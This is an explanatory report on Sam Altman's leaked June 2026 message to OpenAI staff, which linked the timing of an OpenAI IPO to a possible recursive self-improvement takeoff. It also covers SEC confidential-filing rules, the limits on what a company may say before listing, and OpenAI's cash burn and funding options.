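# Sam Altman's June 2026 message to OpenAI staff on IPO timing and AI that builds AI

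## What Altman told staff, and the terms needed to read it

On 8 June 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, wrote to his staff on Slack, a workplace messaging service, about when the company might first sell shares to the public. He expected that to happen "within the next year". But he said that the faster AI seemed likely to improve itself, the better it could be for OpenAI to stay private while that was happening. He added that the company's need for money to pay for computing could lead it to sell shares sooner. The Information, a technology news site, published parts of the message two days later.

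Altman tied the date of OpenAI's IPO partly to the speed of a technical development that had not yet happened, whereas companies usually time an IPO by market conditions and their own finances. Much of the confusion about his message comes from readers who took this conditional statement as a forecast.

### Listings, private companies and self-improving AI

An initial public offering (IPO), or listing, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone can buy them on a stock exchange. Until then the company is private. It is owned by founders, employees and private investors, and it has to tell outsiders little about its finances. A public company can raise money from far more people, but it must publish its accounts, and public trading sets its share price every day. Fortune (2025), in a December article about Altman's reluctance to run a public company, listed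 the usual drawbacks as more scrutiny, greater regulatory oversight and less influence for founders. Altman also saw an attraction, and thought it "cool that public markets get to participate in value creation".

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its operating company is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Despite the word "public", OpenAI was a private company at the time of the message, so its shares were not traded on a stock exchange. Microsoft and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation were large shareholders, alongside employees and other investors. OpenAI was one of the most valuable private companies in the world, with a private market valuation of roughly $852 billion according to Siebert's *OpenAI Just Blinked*, a commentary on a brokerage's blog.

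Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI building better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. A takeoff is the period when this loop greatly speeds up AI progress, and a fast takeoff is a short one. People in the industry use "RSI" for quite different degrees of automation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, discussing OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes full RSI as requiring a system that designs its own successor without human help. Altman has used the term more loosely, saying in June 2025 that a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" was already under way, while granting that this was not the same as an AI system rewriting its own code with no human involved (Fortune, 2025).

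### The leak and its date

The published accounts of the message go back to a story in The Information, which either saw the message or had someone read it out. Babu relayed the story for Reuters on 10 June in *OpenAI expects to go public 'within the next year,' the Information reports*. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Sees OpenAI Going Public Within the Next Year* (2026) summarizes it, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO 'Within the Next Year'* has the fullest set of quotations. All three credit The Information, so they are not independent evidence of the message's contents.

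There is still fair reason to trust the quotations. OpenAI did not dispute them. It told Reuters that it had nothing to add to its Monday statement, and a spokesperson declined to comment to PYMNTS. In the Monday statement, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document that comes before an IPO. It wrote that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". That supports the cautious half of what Altman reportedly told staff. The statement does not mention self-improving AI, so the leak is the only evidence from June for that part.

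The Information's story also covered a forthcoming OpenAI model, which came first in the headline, as listed by Byoviral's *OpenAI Preps New AI Model* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had told colleagues about the model, codenamed 5.6. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* reports that he called it a big step up from its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and that a June release was possible.

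Altman and Pachocki probably did not write a joint memo. Bloomberg Law introduced the model with the word "Separately", and PYMNTS credited the news to "another OpenAI executive". GMT8 Press' *OpenAI secretly started the IPO process* mentions an internal message from the chief scientist, which would settle the matter if the article were reliable, but it names him as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2024. OpenAI launched the model in June as GPT-5.6, though LifeArchitect.ai (2026) noted that the public could not use it at first.

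Bloomberg Law and Newsquawk's *OpenAI reportedly prepares new AI model and expects to go public* both date Altman's message to Monday, which was 8 June. Babu says "earlier this week". PYMNTS places it at roughly the same time as OpenAI's announcement of the filing, which is dated 8 June. Some accounts give 9 June, probably because of a mistake about when the filing was announced. Siebert says OpenAI filed on 8 June and announced it a day later, but OpenAI's own page contradicts this. The Information published on Wednesday 10 June.

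### What he wrote, and what reporters wrote for him

The accounts quote Altman directly on "within the next year". They agree on the verb "expects" but put it outside the quotation marks, so it is a paraphrase. An expectation is weaker than a plan, and Altman immediately made the timing even less definite by adding that "many things could cause it to be sooner or later in that range".

Taken literally, "in that range" means Altman was unsure of the month but fairly sure the IPO would happen within the twelve months. His remarks on self-improvement fit badly with this, because if OpenAI stayed private while AI remade the world, the wait could easily last more than a year. The quotations don't make clear whether he meant a delay within the range or one that went past it.

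He also explained why OpenAI had filed before choosing a date, saying that "filing now gives us optionality if we want to go sooner", as quoted by The Information. Optionality means being able to do something without having to do it. By this account, the filing made an early listing possible without committing the company to anything, which is also what OpenAI told the public that day. The Decoder wrote that the filing was "just" about optionality, but "just" was its own word, and Altman's quoted words do not rule out other motives.

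Altman's statement about how self-improvement could affect IPO timing survives in two quoted pieces. "The faster the potential RSI takeoff looks like it could be," he wrote, "the more it could be advantageous to delay an IPO." The second piece gives the reason, which is that the "technology and the world may change in surprising ways" and "there might be ...". PYMNTS joins the two pieces with the words "because the", which are outside the quotation marks, so a reporter made the causal link explicit. The inference is safe because "during that time" has to refer to some period, and the takeoff is the only one mentioned.

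Altman hedged nearly every clause. He called the takeoff "potential" and said that delay "could be" advantageous and that there "might be" good reasons for it. He suggested that a faster takeoff would give OpenAI more reason to wait, but he set no threshold at which it would call off a listing.

The reasoning depends on how fast the takeoff *looks like it could be*. It would apply even if OpenAI had not built a self-improving system or come close to one, because a change in its leaders' expectations would be enough. That makes the argument more usable as a guide to timing, since a company can act on a forecast before the event. It is also harder for an outsider to check, because Altman's expectations are not public. The quoted fragments also don't include an explanation of the "good reasons".

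Reporters made Altman's message sound slightly more definite than it was. PYMNTS wrote that rapid progress would make a quicker listing "less likely", and Babu wrote that it could weaken the push for one. Altman had written about what would be advantageous for OpenAI, which the company might not do with investors and staff pressing for a sale.

The phrase that AI "can create new AI" is also a gloss. It appears in PYMNTS's explanation of RSI, and Babu's version adds "on its own", which implies the strict sense of the term, with no human involved. Altman may have meant that. Given his "larval version" remark the year before, he may equally have meant that AI does a growing share of the work while people still direct it. The difference affects how soon his condition could apply. AI was already helping OpenAI's researchers in June 2026, and a takeoff that begins with such help might look fast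 well before any AI designed its successor alone.

Altman's point about money is available only in paraphrase. PYMNTS reports that he wrote that the funding OpenAI needs for "compute and infrastructure buildout" could speed up the IPO. Compute means computing power, in practice chips and the data centres that house them. Newsquawk uses the same phrase about the buildout, perhaps because both outlets were following The Information's sentence. The substance is therefore reasonably secure, but Altman may have presented the need for cash as a serious rival to the case for waiting, or only mentioned it in passing. Quoting the message for its view of self-improvement leaves unclear how he weighed the two.

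Altman ended by telling staff that OpenAI would launch a tender offer, an organised sale in which they can sell shares at a set price without a listing. Babu quotes only the words "very soon" from this part of the message and paraphrases the price as $687.69 a share. The offer bears on IPO timing because a listing is one of the main ways employees of a private company turn their shares into cash, so staff who can sell some shares without one have less reason to mind a delay.

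### Where "2027" came from

"Within the next year," counted from 8 June 2026, runs to early June 2027. The quoted parts of the message don't specify a calendar year. A listing in September 2026, which Reuters had earlier reported as the earliest possible date, would have met Altman's expectation, and so would one in May 2027.

The Decoder, under a headline saying that the IPO "slips", added its own observation that a slip to 2027 "would surprise many", especially with Anthropic apparently about to list within weeks. Developments Today's *OpenAI's IPO Timeline Shifts* repeats the remark almost word for word but says that Altman "acknowledged" it. TokenFeed reported that he told staff a 2027 listing "would not surprise him", which attributes the remark to him and reverses its meaning. The short post *OpenAI IPO Delayed to 2027 as Company Focuses on Self-Learning AI* (2026) left out the surprise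 and reported that Altman had told employees the IPO was postponed to 2027 because of progress in AI. The overlap in wording and detail suggests that all three drew on The Decoder or a very similar source, though only the Developments Today article makes the borrowing plain.

Whether Altman's timeline counts as a delay depends on which earlier date it is compared with. "Within the next year" sounds like a delay next to a September debut. The Information, as relayed by PYMNTS, contrasted his cautious tone with investors' growing belief in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to list at valuations of around $1 trillion. But in October 2025, according to Fortune's December article, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, was aiming for a 2027 listing, with a filing perhaps in late 2026. Compared with that plan, the filing came early and the listing had not slipped.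 Altman had said in December that he did not know whether OpenAI would go public in 2026.

Altman's June message left both 2026 and 2027 open for the listing, though readers who know what OpenAI's leaders said later may read a year into it. In August, Friar told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if growth held up, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*. In September, Altman said "not 2026" on the record, according to Ma (2026), *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*.

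### The claim that self-improvement was six months away

A more consequential error concerned the technology. On 10 June, Miller (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's Path to Recursive Self-Improvement and Impacts on IPO Timing* that Altman had described OpenAI as on the verge of RSI "within approximately six months". That would have been far bigger news than the IPO date, but the quotations from the message contain no timeline for RSI.

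The six-month figure looks like an inference from the IPO timing. Altman expected an IPO within a year, and perhaps much sooner, and thought RSI might delay it. The reasoning would be that RSI can only delay an IPO that hasn't happened yet, so it must be due before the IPO, and therefore within months.

But by Altman's own wording, the *prospect* of a takeoff is enough to justify a delay, and a prospect can influence a decision years before the event. The inference also confuses two meanings of speed. In discussions of AI, a fast takeoff is one that is over quickly once it starts, whenever that is. A takeoff might begin in 2040 and last three weeks, or begin tomorrow and last a decade. Altman was writing a chat message, and in casual English "faster" can also mean "sooner", so he may have had a bit of both in mind, though even then he would not have given a date.

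Bad copying made Altman's message easier to misread. GMT8 Press, whose text reads like a translation out of English and back, directly quotes him as saying "The potential for an RSI breakthrough seems to be accelerating". His original sentence was about what would follow if a takeoff looked fast, but the garbled version has him reporting that something is already speeding up. Readers were also primed to believe this because Anthropic had warned in early June that full RSI, though not yet achieved, "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

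*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), published that same Monday, points to a slower schedule. It sets out OpenAI's plans for the public, and the first of its three goals is an automated AI researcher, a system that can take over more and more of the research process. Altman and Pachocki wrote that their internal belief was that by March 2028 "a significant fraction of our research" might be done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". That is 21 months after the message, and it falls well short of an AI that builds its successor alone. Still, they expected AI research done by AI to set the pace of progress "within the next few years".

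The leaked words give no sign that Altman privately expected faster progress than the published plan, though he may have. Neither does GPT-5.6, the model Pachocki was promoting to staff that week. When it came out, OpenAI judged in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, that none of the three versions reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

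## How a confidential filing keeps the listing date open

OpenAI's public statement of 8 June also describes the "optionality" that Altman mentioned to staff. The company wrote that it was announcing the confidential S-1 because it expected the news to leak, and that it had not decided on timing. It called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs" and said the filing gave it "the option to go public sooner".

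That is a fair description of how US listings work. An SEC review takes up most of the time before a listing, and the SEC can conduct it in private. A company that has finished the review can list about a month after it decides to go ahead, and one that changes its mind during the review can usually withdraw without publishing its accounts.

### From draft to first trade

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must register them with the SEC. Its registration statement, the S-1, contains its accounts, a description of the business and its risks, and the terms of the sale. Most of this goes into the prospectus, which investors are supposed to base their decision on. Companies historically had to file the S-1 publicly from the start, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains, so competitors could study it while the SEC was still asking questions. In 2012 Congress let smaller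 companies submit a draft privately. SEC staff opened a similar route to companies of every size in July 2017. OpenAI is far too big for the 2012 law, so it must be using the 2017 route.

The draft must be substantially complete, but it commits the company to very little. According to the SEC's staff FAQ, *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a draft does not legally count as a filing, so nobody has to sign it, the auditors need not formally consent, and the company owes no fee.

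SEC staff then read the draft and send written comments, usually after about four weeks for the first set. The company answers and submits an amended draft, and this repeats until the staff have no more questions. In *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* (2017), which opened the private route to all companies, the SEC's staff say they will consider reasonable requests for a faster review. A company that has doubts can also take its time over its answers, or stop. Cooley PubCo (2025), a law firm's blog, notes that a company that gives up at this stage may avoid public disclosure altogether. It will still have spent a good deal on lawyers and auditors, and OpenAI would also face questions about why it stopped, since it has announced its filing.

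Backing out does much more damage once the company files publicly. It must then publish a signed S-1 with audit reports, along with every earlier draft, and pay the filing fee. It must wait at least 15 days before starting its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors. It can still withdraw, but what it has published stays public. WeWork, the office-rental company, published its S-1 in August 2019 and withdrew it at the end of September. By then, investors had read about its losses and its chief executive had lost his job.

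During the roadshow, the banks collect orders from investors, and the terms can still change. Anthropic (2026) began its roadshow offering 825 million shares and settled on 980 million eight days later. A company can still postpone during the roadshow, and some do when markets fall. On the last day, the SEC declares the registration effective, which makes sales legal, and the company and its banks set the price. Trading normally starts the next morning. By then the company has signed a contract with its banks, so pricing is in practice its last chance to change its mind.

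### What the June filing bought

Anthropic's listing is one measure of how long each stage takes. The company submitted its draft on 1 June 2026 and announced the submission the same day. It filed publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The process took 171 days, 147 of them before the public filing and 24 after. The public stage could hardly have been shorter, since the roadshow began on the first day the rules allowed.

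A company that had prepared nothing and moved at Anthropic's pace would therefore need nearly six months from its first draft to its first trade, but less than a month if its draft had already been reviewed. OpenAI's filing let it go public "sooner" in that it could do up to five months of the work before deciding whether to list.

Waiting is just as easy, because the rules set a minimum gap between public filing and roadshow but no maximum length for the private review. OpenAI had been preparing for some time. AP's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026) quotes Sarah Friar, the finance chief, as saying in an April interview, "I want us to be ready". She declined to give a date but said OpenAI already measured its revenue the way a public company would have to report it. OpenAI had also cleared two obstacles by June. It had finished reorganising as a public benefit corporation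 the year before, and in May it had won a court case in which co-founder Elon Musk tried to undo its conversion to a for-profit business.

This procedure suits the condition Altman described to staff. OpenAI's leaders could keep the draft in review while they watched whether their own research made a takeoff look likely, then decide a month or two before the first trade. They would do better to decide before the public filing, because a prospectus has to be accurate when the shares are sold. If OpenAI's systems began to improve very quickly during the roadshow, the company might have to rewrite the document while investors were reading it.

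Outsiders cannot see the SEC's review of a confidential filing, just as they cannot see Altman's expectations. Until OpenAI files publicly, they cannot tell whether a delay is due to slow answers to the SEC, a poor market, a better offer from private investors or a belief that AI self-improvement is near.

### When the accounts go stale

OpenAI can't hold a finished draft indefinitely without updating it, because the accounts in it go out of date. According to *2.4 Financial Statement Periods Presented*, in Deloitte's IPO guide, the latest balance sheet must generally be no more than 134 days old, both when the company files and when the registration takes effect. Third-quarter accounts can be used for longer, until the 45th day after the financial year ends, under the SEC's rule for first-time filers as reproduced by PwC. From then on, the company needs audited accounts for the full year.

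Anthropic ran into this limit when its accounts to 30 June went stale on 12 November, two days after its roadshow could begin. FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?*, a forecasting page, concluded that the company would have to add third-quarter figures before pricing, and put the earliest realistic date at 18 or 19 November. Anthropic priced on the 18th, and by then it was showing investors third-quarter results on its offering website.

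Assuming that OpenAI's financial year ends on 31 December, it could use its accounts to 30 September 2026 until Tuesday 16 February 2027. The 45th day after the year-end is Sunday 14 February and the Monday is a public holiday, so Latham & Watkins' *Staleness Calculator for US Issuers* extends the deadline to Tuesday. The banks have a slightly earlier deadline because they want a "comfort letter" from the accountants, saying that they have seen nothing to suggest the figures have gone wrong since the last audit or review. Accountants can give that assurance in the usual form only up to 134 days after the end of the period they last examined, which here means 11 February.

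After that, OpenAI could not list until its auditors had finished auditing its 2026 accounts, which for a large company often takes until late February or March. It could then use those accounts until 14 May, and accounts for the first quarter of 2027 until 12 August. So OpenAI could list at most times of the year, but there is a gap in late winter, and if it decided in January to go ahead, it would have very little time to list before the gap began.

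### How late OpenAI could decide

Altman's "within the next year" ran until about 8 June 2027. Counting back Anthropic's 24 days from then gives a public filing on 15 May, but that is a Saturday, and the Memorial Day holiday on 31 May would interrupt the roadshow. To have as many working days as Anthropic had, OpenAI would need to file publicly by about Wednesday 12 May.

| Step | Anthropic | Days from draft | Latest date for OpenAI |
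|---|---|---|---|
| Draft S-1 goes to the SEC | 1 June 2026 | 0 | Done by 8 June 2026 |
| Public filing | 26 October 2026 | 147 | 12 May 2027 |
| Roadshow begins | 10 November 2026 | 162 | 27 May 2027 |
| Registration takes effect, company sets price | 18 November 2026 | 170 | 7 June 2027 |
| First trade | 19 November 2026 | 171 | 8 June 2027 |

On 12 May OpenAI could still file with its audited 2026 accounts, two days before the deadline for using them. It would then have to add first-quarter figures before pricing, much as Anthropic added its third-quarter figures.

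The biggest assumption behind these dates is that the SEC's staff would have no questions left by May. If OpenAI had kept its draft up to date, its leaders could perhaps wait until April to decide, leaving the banks a few weeks to prepare. If they had let the draft go out of date, they would need new accounts and probably another round of comments, so early March looks like a more realistic deadline. Both deadlines are rough estimates, which also assume that OpenAI could run its public stage as fast as Anthropic did and that investors would be buying in June.

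The rules look fairly stable. The SEC widened private review in March 2025 but did not change the procedure for IPOs, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Fried Frank Discusses SEC Expansion of Nonpublic Review Accommodations for Registration Statements* (2025). Its staff applied the same 15-day condition when they extended the system to some asset-backed securities in September 2026, as Deloitte's *SEC Extends Draft Registration Statement Accommodations to Certain Issuers of Asset-Backed Securities* (2026) reports. A larger reform could arrive in time to affect offerings in 2027. Davis Polk's *SEC proposes reforms to registered offerings and public company reporting framework* describes it as aimed mainly at companies that are already public, so it may make little difference to a first listing.

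By the same arithmetic, Altman's timetable was undemanding. A company moving at Anthropic's pace could have submitted its first draft as late as 19 December 2026 and still been trading by 8 June 2027. At the early end, 171 days after OpenAI's announcement is 26 November 2026, when US markets are closed for Thanksgiving. On the day of the announcement, Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026) reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* that a listing could come as soon as the fall. That was possible, but a September debut would have required a much quicker review than Anthropic got.

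### What a company may say while it waits

The Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company to offer its shares before it has filed a registration statement. The SEC reads "offer" broadly, so an enthusiastic interview can count as one if it raises investors' interest in the shares. Lawyers call a premature offer gun-jumping. Submitting a confidential draft does not lift the ban, because the SEC staff do not treat the draft as a filing for this purpose. In June, OpenAI had submitted its S-1 confidentially but still had to avoid statements that could count as an offer.

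OpenAI used the exception in Rule 135, which lets a company announce a planned offering without the announcement counting as an offer, if it keeps to a short list of facts. The permitted facts, listed in eCFR's *§ 230.135 Notice of proposed registered offerings*, include the company's name, the amount and basic terms of the securities, the anticipated timing, and a brief statement of the manner and purpose of the sale. The company may not name its banks. It must also say that the notice is not an offer, which is why OpenAI's statement ends with a legal paragraph.

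Rule 135 allows a company to mention the timing of an offering, so OpenAI could say that it had not fixed a date. Its remark that some plans would be easier to carry out as a private company explains the timing and does not seem intended to drum up demand. The statement does not mention revenue, products or the company's valuation. Ghaffary and Lipschultz, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI was working with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. They could do so because Rule 135 does not bind the press.

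Anthropic had issued a drier notice under the same rule a week earlier. It too wrote of having "the option to go public", and it used the conventional wording that the offering would depend on "market conditions and other factors". OpenAI didn't mention market conditions and gave its own plans as the reason it might wait, which is closer to what Altman was telling his staff.

Announcing the confidential filing carried a small risk. SEC staff warn that a company's statement about its offering may affect whether the agency can withhold the draft from someone who requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. OpenAI expected the news to leak anyway, so it presumably thought the risk was worth taking.

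The limits on what a company can say about its offering loosen in stages. Since 2019, an SEC rule has let companies of any size privately sound out large institutional investors, even before filing. After the public filing, a company can publish a more detailed notice under Rule 134, and its executives can pitch investors in person. Written sales material remains tightly controlled until the registration takes effect.

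### When a message to staff leaks

Altman wrote his message to employees and someone else passed it to a reporter, so it was not a company announcement. The SEC may still take an interest in internal messages, because employees often own shares and may want to buy more in the IPO, and an executive who writes to thousands of people can expect some of it to leak. If a court finds that a company made an illegal offer, people who bought the shares can demand their money back for up to a year. The SEC can also hold up the registration until the publicity has died down, so a careless remark can delay a listing.

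Google faced this problem days before its listing in August 2004. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given *Playboy* an interview in April, shortly before the company filed its S-1, and the magazine published it as Google was preparing to set its share price. On 13 August, Google amended its registration statement to include the whole interview as an appendix, which made the company answerable for what they had said. It also told investors that it denied breaking the law, but that if a court disagreed it might have to buy back the shares at the original price with interest. The SEC let the sale go ahead, and Google priced its shares on 18 August.

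The case of Groupon, the discount-voucher company, is closer to OpenAI's because it involved a staff memo. In late August 2011 its chief executive, Andrew Mason, wrote to employees to rebut press criticism of the company's finances and tell them how well the business was doing. The memo soon reached the press. Groupon had filed publicly in June, so investors were already considering the shares, and Mason was now making a case for the company outside the prospectus. Groupon listed on 4 November, ten weeks after the memo. Commentators linked the memo to the delay in listing, but it is hard to say how much it mattered. Stock markets had fallen sharply that August, and SEC staff were disputing Groupon's accounting. In September the company amended its S-1 and cut its reported revenue for 2010 by more than half.

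The leaked parts of Altman's message look much less like a sales pitch than either of these. Mason told his staff that the business was thriving, whereas the quoted parts of Altman's message contain no claims about OpenAI's revenue or growth, and in the most striking passage he argues for delaying the sale. In addition, Rule 135 lets a company discuss timing openly. No account of the leak says that the SEC objected, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI broke a rule.

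Under these restrictions, companies preparing an IPO usually decline to comment on almost everything, so OpenAI's failure to dispute the quotations is weaker evidence that they were accurate than it would be at another time. It is still some evidence, because a company that has published a Rule 135 notice may publish a correction. FindLaw's *§ 17.230.135 Notice of proposed registered offerings* limits the correction to what is needed to fix inaccuracies others have published about the offering. OpenAI could have used this to correct a wrong date, but it chose to add nothing.

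If SEC staff asked OpenAI about the message during their review, the question should eventually become public. The staff publish their comment letters and the company's replies, including those on confidential drafts, but no earlier than 20 business days after the registration takes effect. That means mid-December 2026 at the earliest for Anthropic, while the waiting period for OpenAI won't begin until it lists.

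## How the cost of computing pushes towards an earlier listing

The confidential filing lets OpenAI delay listing for as long as it can pay its bills, the largest of which is for computing. Altman told staff that the money OpenAI needed for its computing buildout could bring the listing forward. Outsiders can put rough numbers on this funding need, unlike his expectations about self-improving AI.

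Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*, quotes OpenAI's president as calling the company a simple business: "we rent, buy, build, compute, we resell it at a positive margin". OpenAI still loses a lot of money, partly because it uses some of its computing to train new models, do research and serve people who pay nothing, instead of reselling it. According to PYMNTS, only 5.5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were paying customers in June.

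### From a contract to a cash shortage

A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, so OpenAI has to order capacity before it knows how much its customers will want. Its contracts commit it to years of payments, which fall due once the chips are running, whether or not revenue has grown as planned. If OpenAI pays out more cash than it takes in, the difference, called cash burn, reduces its bank balance. When the balance runs low, the company has to sell shares, borrow, or persuade its suppliers to wait.

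In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030, CNBC reported. A company presentation from July, obtained by the Financial Times, showed about $856 billion for computing and infrastructure. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the two figures may not cover the same things. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) gives a third figure, $750 billion of commitments through 2030. This figure could be lower than July's because a projection can include capacity OpenAI has not yet ordered.

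The July presentation also projected total revenue of about $840 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to IT之家's *AI太烧钱* (2026), a Chinese summary of the FT's report. So OpenAI expected its computing and infrastructure costs over those five years to slightly exceed its revenue, not counting salaries.

With costs fixed this far ahead, most of any revenue shortfall adds to OpenAI's cash burn. The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter. That implies an outlook of about $62 billion, so revenue was running about $1 billion a month below it.

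### Revenue, loss and burn

Reports on OpenAI's finances use several measures, which differed widely in 2025. Revenue was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Spending was $34 billion, according to an FT report cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), so the operating loss was about $21 billion. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) reports a total loss of about $38.5 billion, based on audited documents, which the FT verified. Yet OpenAI burned only $8 billion in cash, according to *OpenAI烧钱速度失控？* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界.

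The operating loss is the cost of running the business minus revenue. It includes shares given to staff, which cost the company no cash at the time. The total loss also includes items unrelated to running the business, such as changes in the book value of financial contracts, which may cost no cash either. Burn excludes these non-cash items but includes the full price of equipment when the company pays for it, whereas the accounts spread that price over several years. Of these measures, burn is the best guide to how soon OpenAI will need more money.

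In June 2026 OpenAI looked well supplied with cash. It had raised $122 billion in March at a post-money valuation of $852 billion, and in February it had planned to burn $25 billion over the year. PYMNTS put annualised revenue at $20 billion, but that figure was probably out of date. OpenAI later forecast revenue of about $35 billion for 2026. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, and at November's pace it would take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth. That leaves about $12.5 billion for the first half, an average annual rate of $25 billion.

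By December, OpenAI's planned cash burn for 2026 had nearly doubled to $45 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites people familiar with the company's finances for that figure and for a further $40 billion in 2027. Spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. 界面's *OpenAI据悉预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元，远高于年初预期* (2026), a Chinese report, attributes the burn mainly to buying computing power, building infrastructure and developing hardware.

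| Measure | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue | About $20 billion, probably out of date (PYMNTS) | About $50 billion (Wall Street Journal) |
| Latest operating loss | About $21 billion for all of 2025 (from FT figures) | About $13.5 billion for the third quarter alone, including pay in shares (FT) |
| Cash burn in 2026 | $25 billion (OpenAI's February plan) | $45 billion (The Information) |
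| Cash burn, 2026 to 2030 | About $305 billion (OpenAI's May projection) | $278 billion (July presentation, FT) |
| Computing costs to 2030 | About $600 billion (CNBC) | About $856 billion, including infrastructure (July presentation, FT) |
| Latest funding | $122 billion in March | About $11 billion of a planned $20 billion (FT) |

Revenue had roughly doubled since the first half of the year, and OpenAI still needed more outside money than it had planned.

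### How long the money would last

At a burn of $45 billion a year, the $122 billion from March would last about 32.5 months, from the start of April 2026 until mid-December 2028. At the $25 billion a year OpenAI was planning in June, it would last almost five years. OpenAI had plenty of money for the current year, so the pressure on Altman in June came from the costs it expected in later years.

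OpenAI did not expect its cash burn to stay level. Its July presentation showed the March money running out in 2028, according to IT之家. The December figures point to a similar date. Burning $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 would use up $85 billion, and OpenAI also spent about $7 billion buying shares from its staff, so about $30 billion would be left at the start of 2028. If the July total of $278 billion still holds, OpenAI will burn $193 billion from 2028 to 2030, or about $5.4 billion a month. At that rate, the remaining $30 billion would run out in mid-June 2028. The true date could be somewhat later, because this estimate leaves out any cash OpenAI already had in March and subtracts all of 2026's burn from the March round.

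The money could also run out much earlier. The forecast that OpenAI will burn $40 billion in 2027 depends on revenue tripling to about $105 billion. If annualised revenue started at $50 billion and rose in a straight line, it would have to reach about $160 billion by the end of 2027, and in the autumn of 2026 it was not rising. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and costs stayed as planned, OpenAI would burn $75 billion in 2027, and the March money would be gone by early December of that year. Costs would probably fall a little, since serving fewer customers takes less computing.

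Investors don't always pay when a funding round closes. Amazon, which had promised $50 billion of the March round, completed its investment only around the start of August, according to a headline on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. Until then OpenAI had less cash than the size of the round suggests. A late payment does no lasting harm if the company can cover its bills in the meantime, but an investor who has attached conditions to an instalment may never pay it.

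Companies also try to raise money long before they run out. A supplier about to build a data centre for OpenAI wants to know that OpenAI can pay rent for years, and investors demand better terms from a company that is short of cash. To have new money a year before mid-2028, OpenAI would need to raise it by about June 2027, when Altman's "within the next year" ended. The matching dates are probably a coincidence, because the burn he knew about in June 2026 was lower. Even so, OpenAI could not put off a listing for long after June 2027 without finding a lot of money elsewhere.

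### Paying for computing without a listing

The simplest alternative to an earlier listing is another private round. In September 2026 OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. Some investors objected to the price, and in October the valuation fell to $1.25 trillion, according to an FT report cited in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). About a week later, with AI shares falling, OpenAI also cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026), which also cites the FT and names the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among the likely largest backers.

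By December OpenAI had secured only about $11 billion of the $20 billion it sought and had given investors more time. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays an FT account in which a financial adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest. At the 2026 rate of cash burn, $11 billion would last about three months and $20 billion a little over five.

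A private round would dilute existing owners only slightly at this valuation. Selling $20 billion of new shares at $1.25 trillion would give the buyers about 1.6% of the company. (CNBC reported that the $1.25 trillion excluded the new money, while *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) gives it as a post-money figure, but the percentage is almost the same either way.) The trouble is that few investors can invest this much. Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted to close the round before Anthropic listed because the two companies draw on similar investors.

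Anthropic then raised more than $100 billion in its November IPO, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). A sale that size would cover more than two years of OpenAI's cash burn. OpenAI might raise less, since its finances look worse, but no private source was offering close to that much in late 2026. CNBC reported that OpenAI's private round was being pitched to investors as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, which suggests that the round was expected to postpone the listing rather than replace it.

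OpenAI also plans to borrow. Debt doesn't dilute shareholders, but OpenAI would have to pay interest however the business is doing. The FT reported that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. At an illustrative interest rate of 10%, borrowing $45 billion to cover one year's burn would add $4.5 billion to the burn in every later year. A government guarantee would make loans cheaper. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, suggested in November 2025 that the US government should "backstop" OpenAI's spending on chips and data centres, but she later withdrew the suggestion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026).

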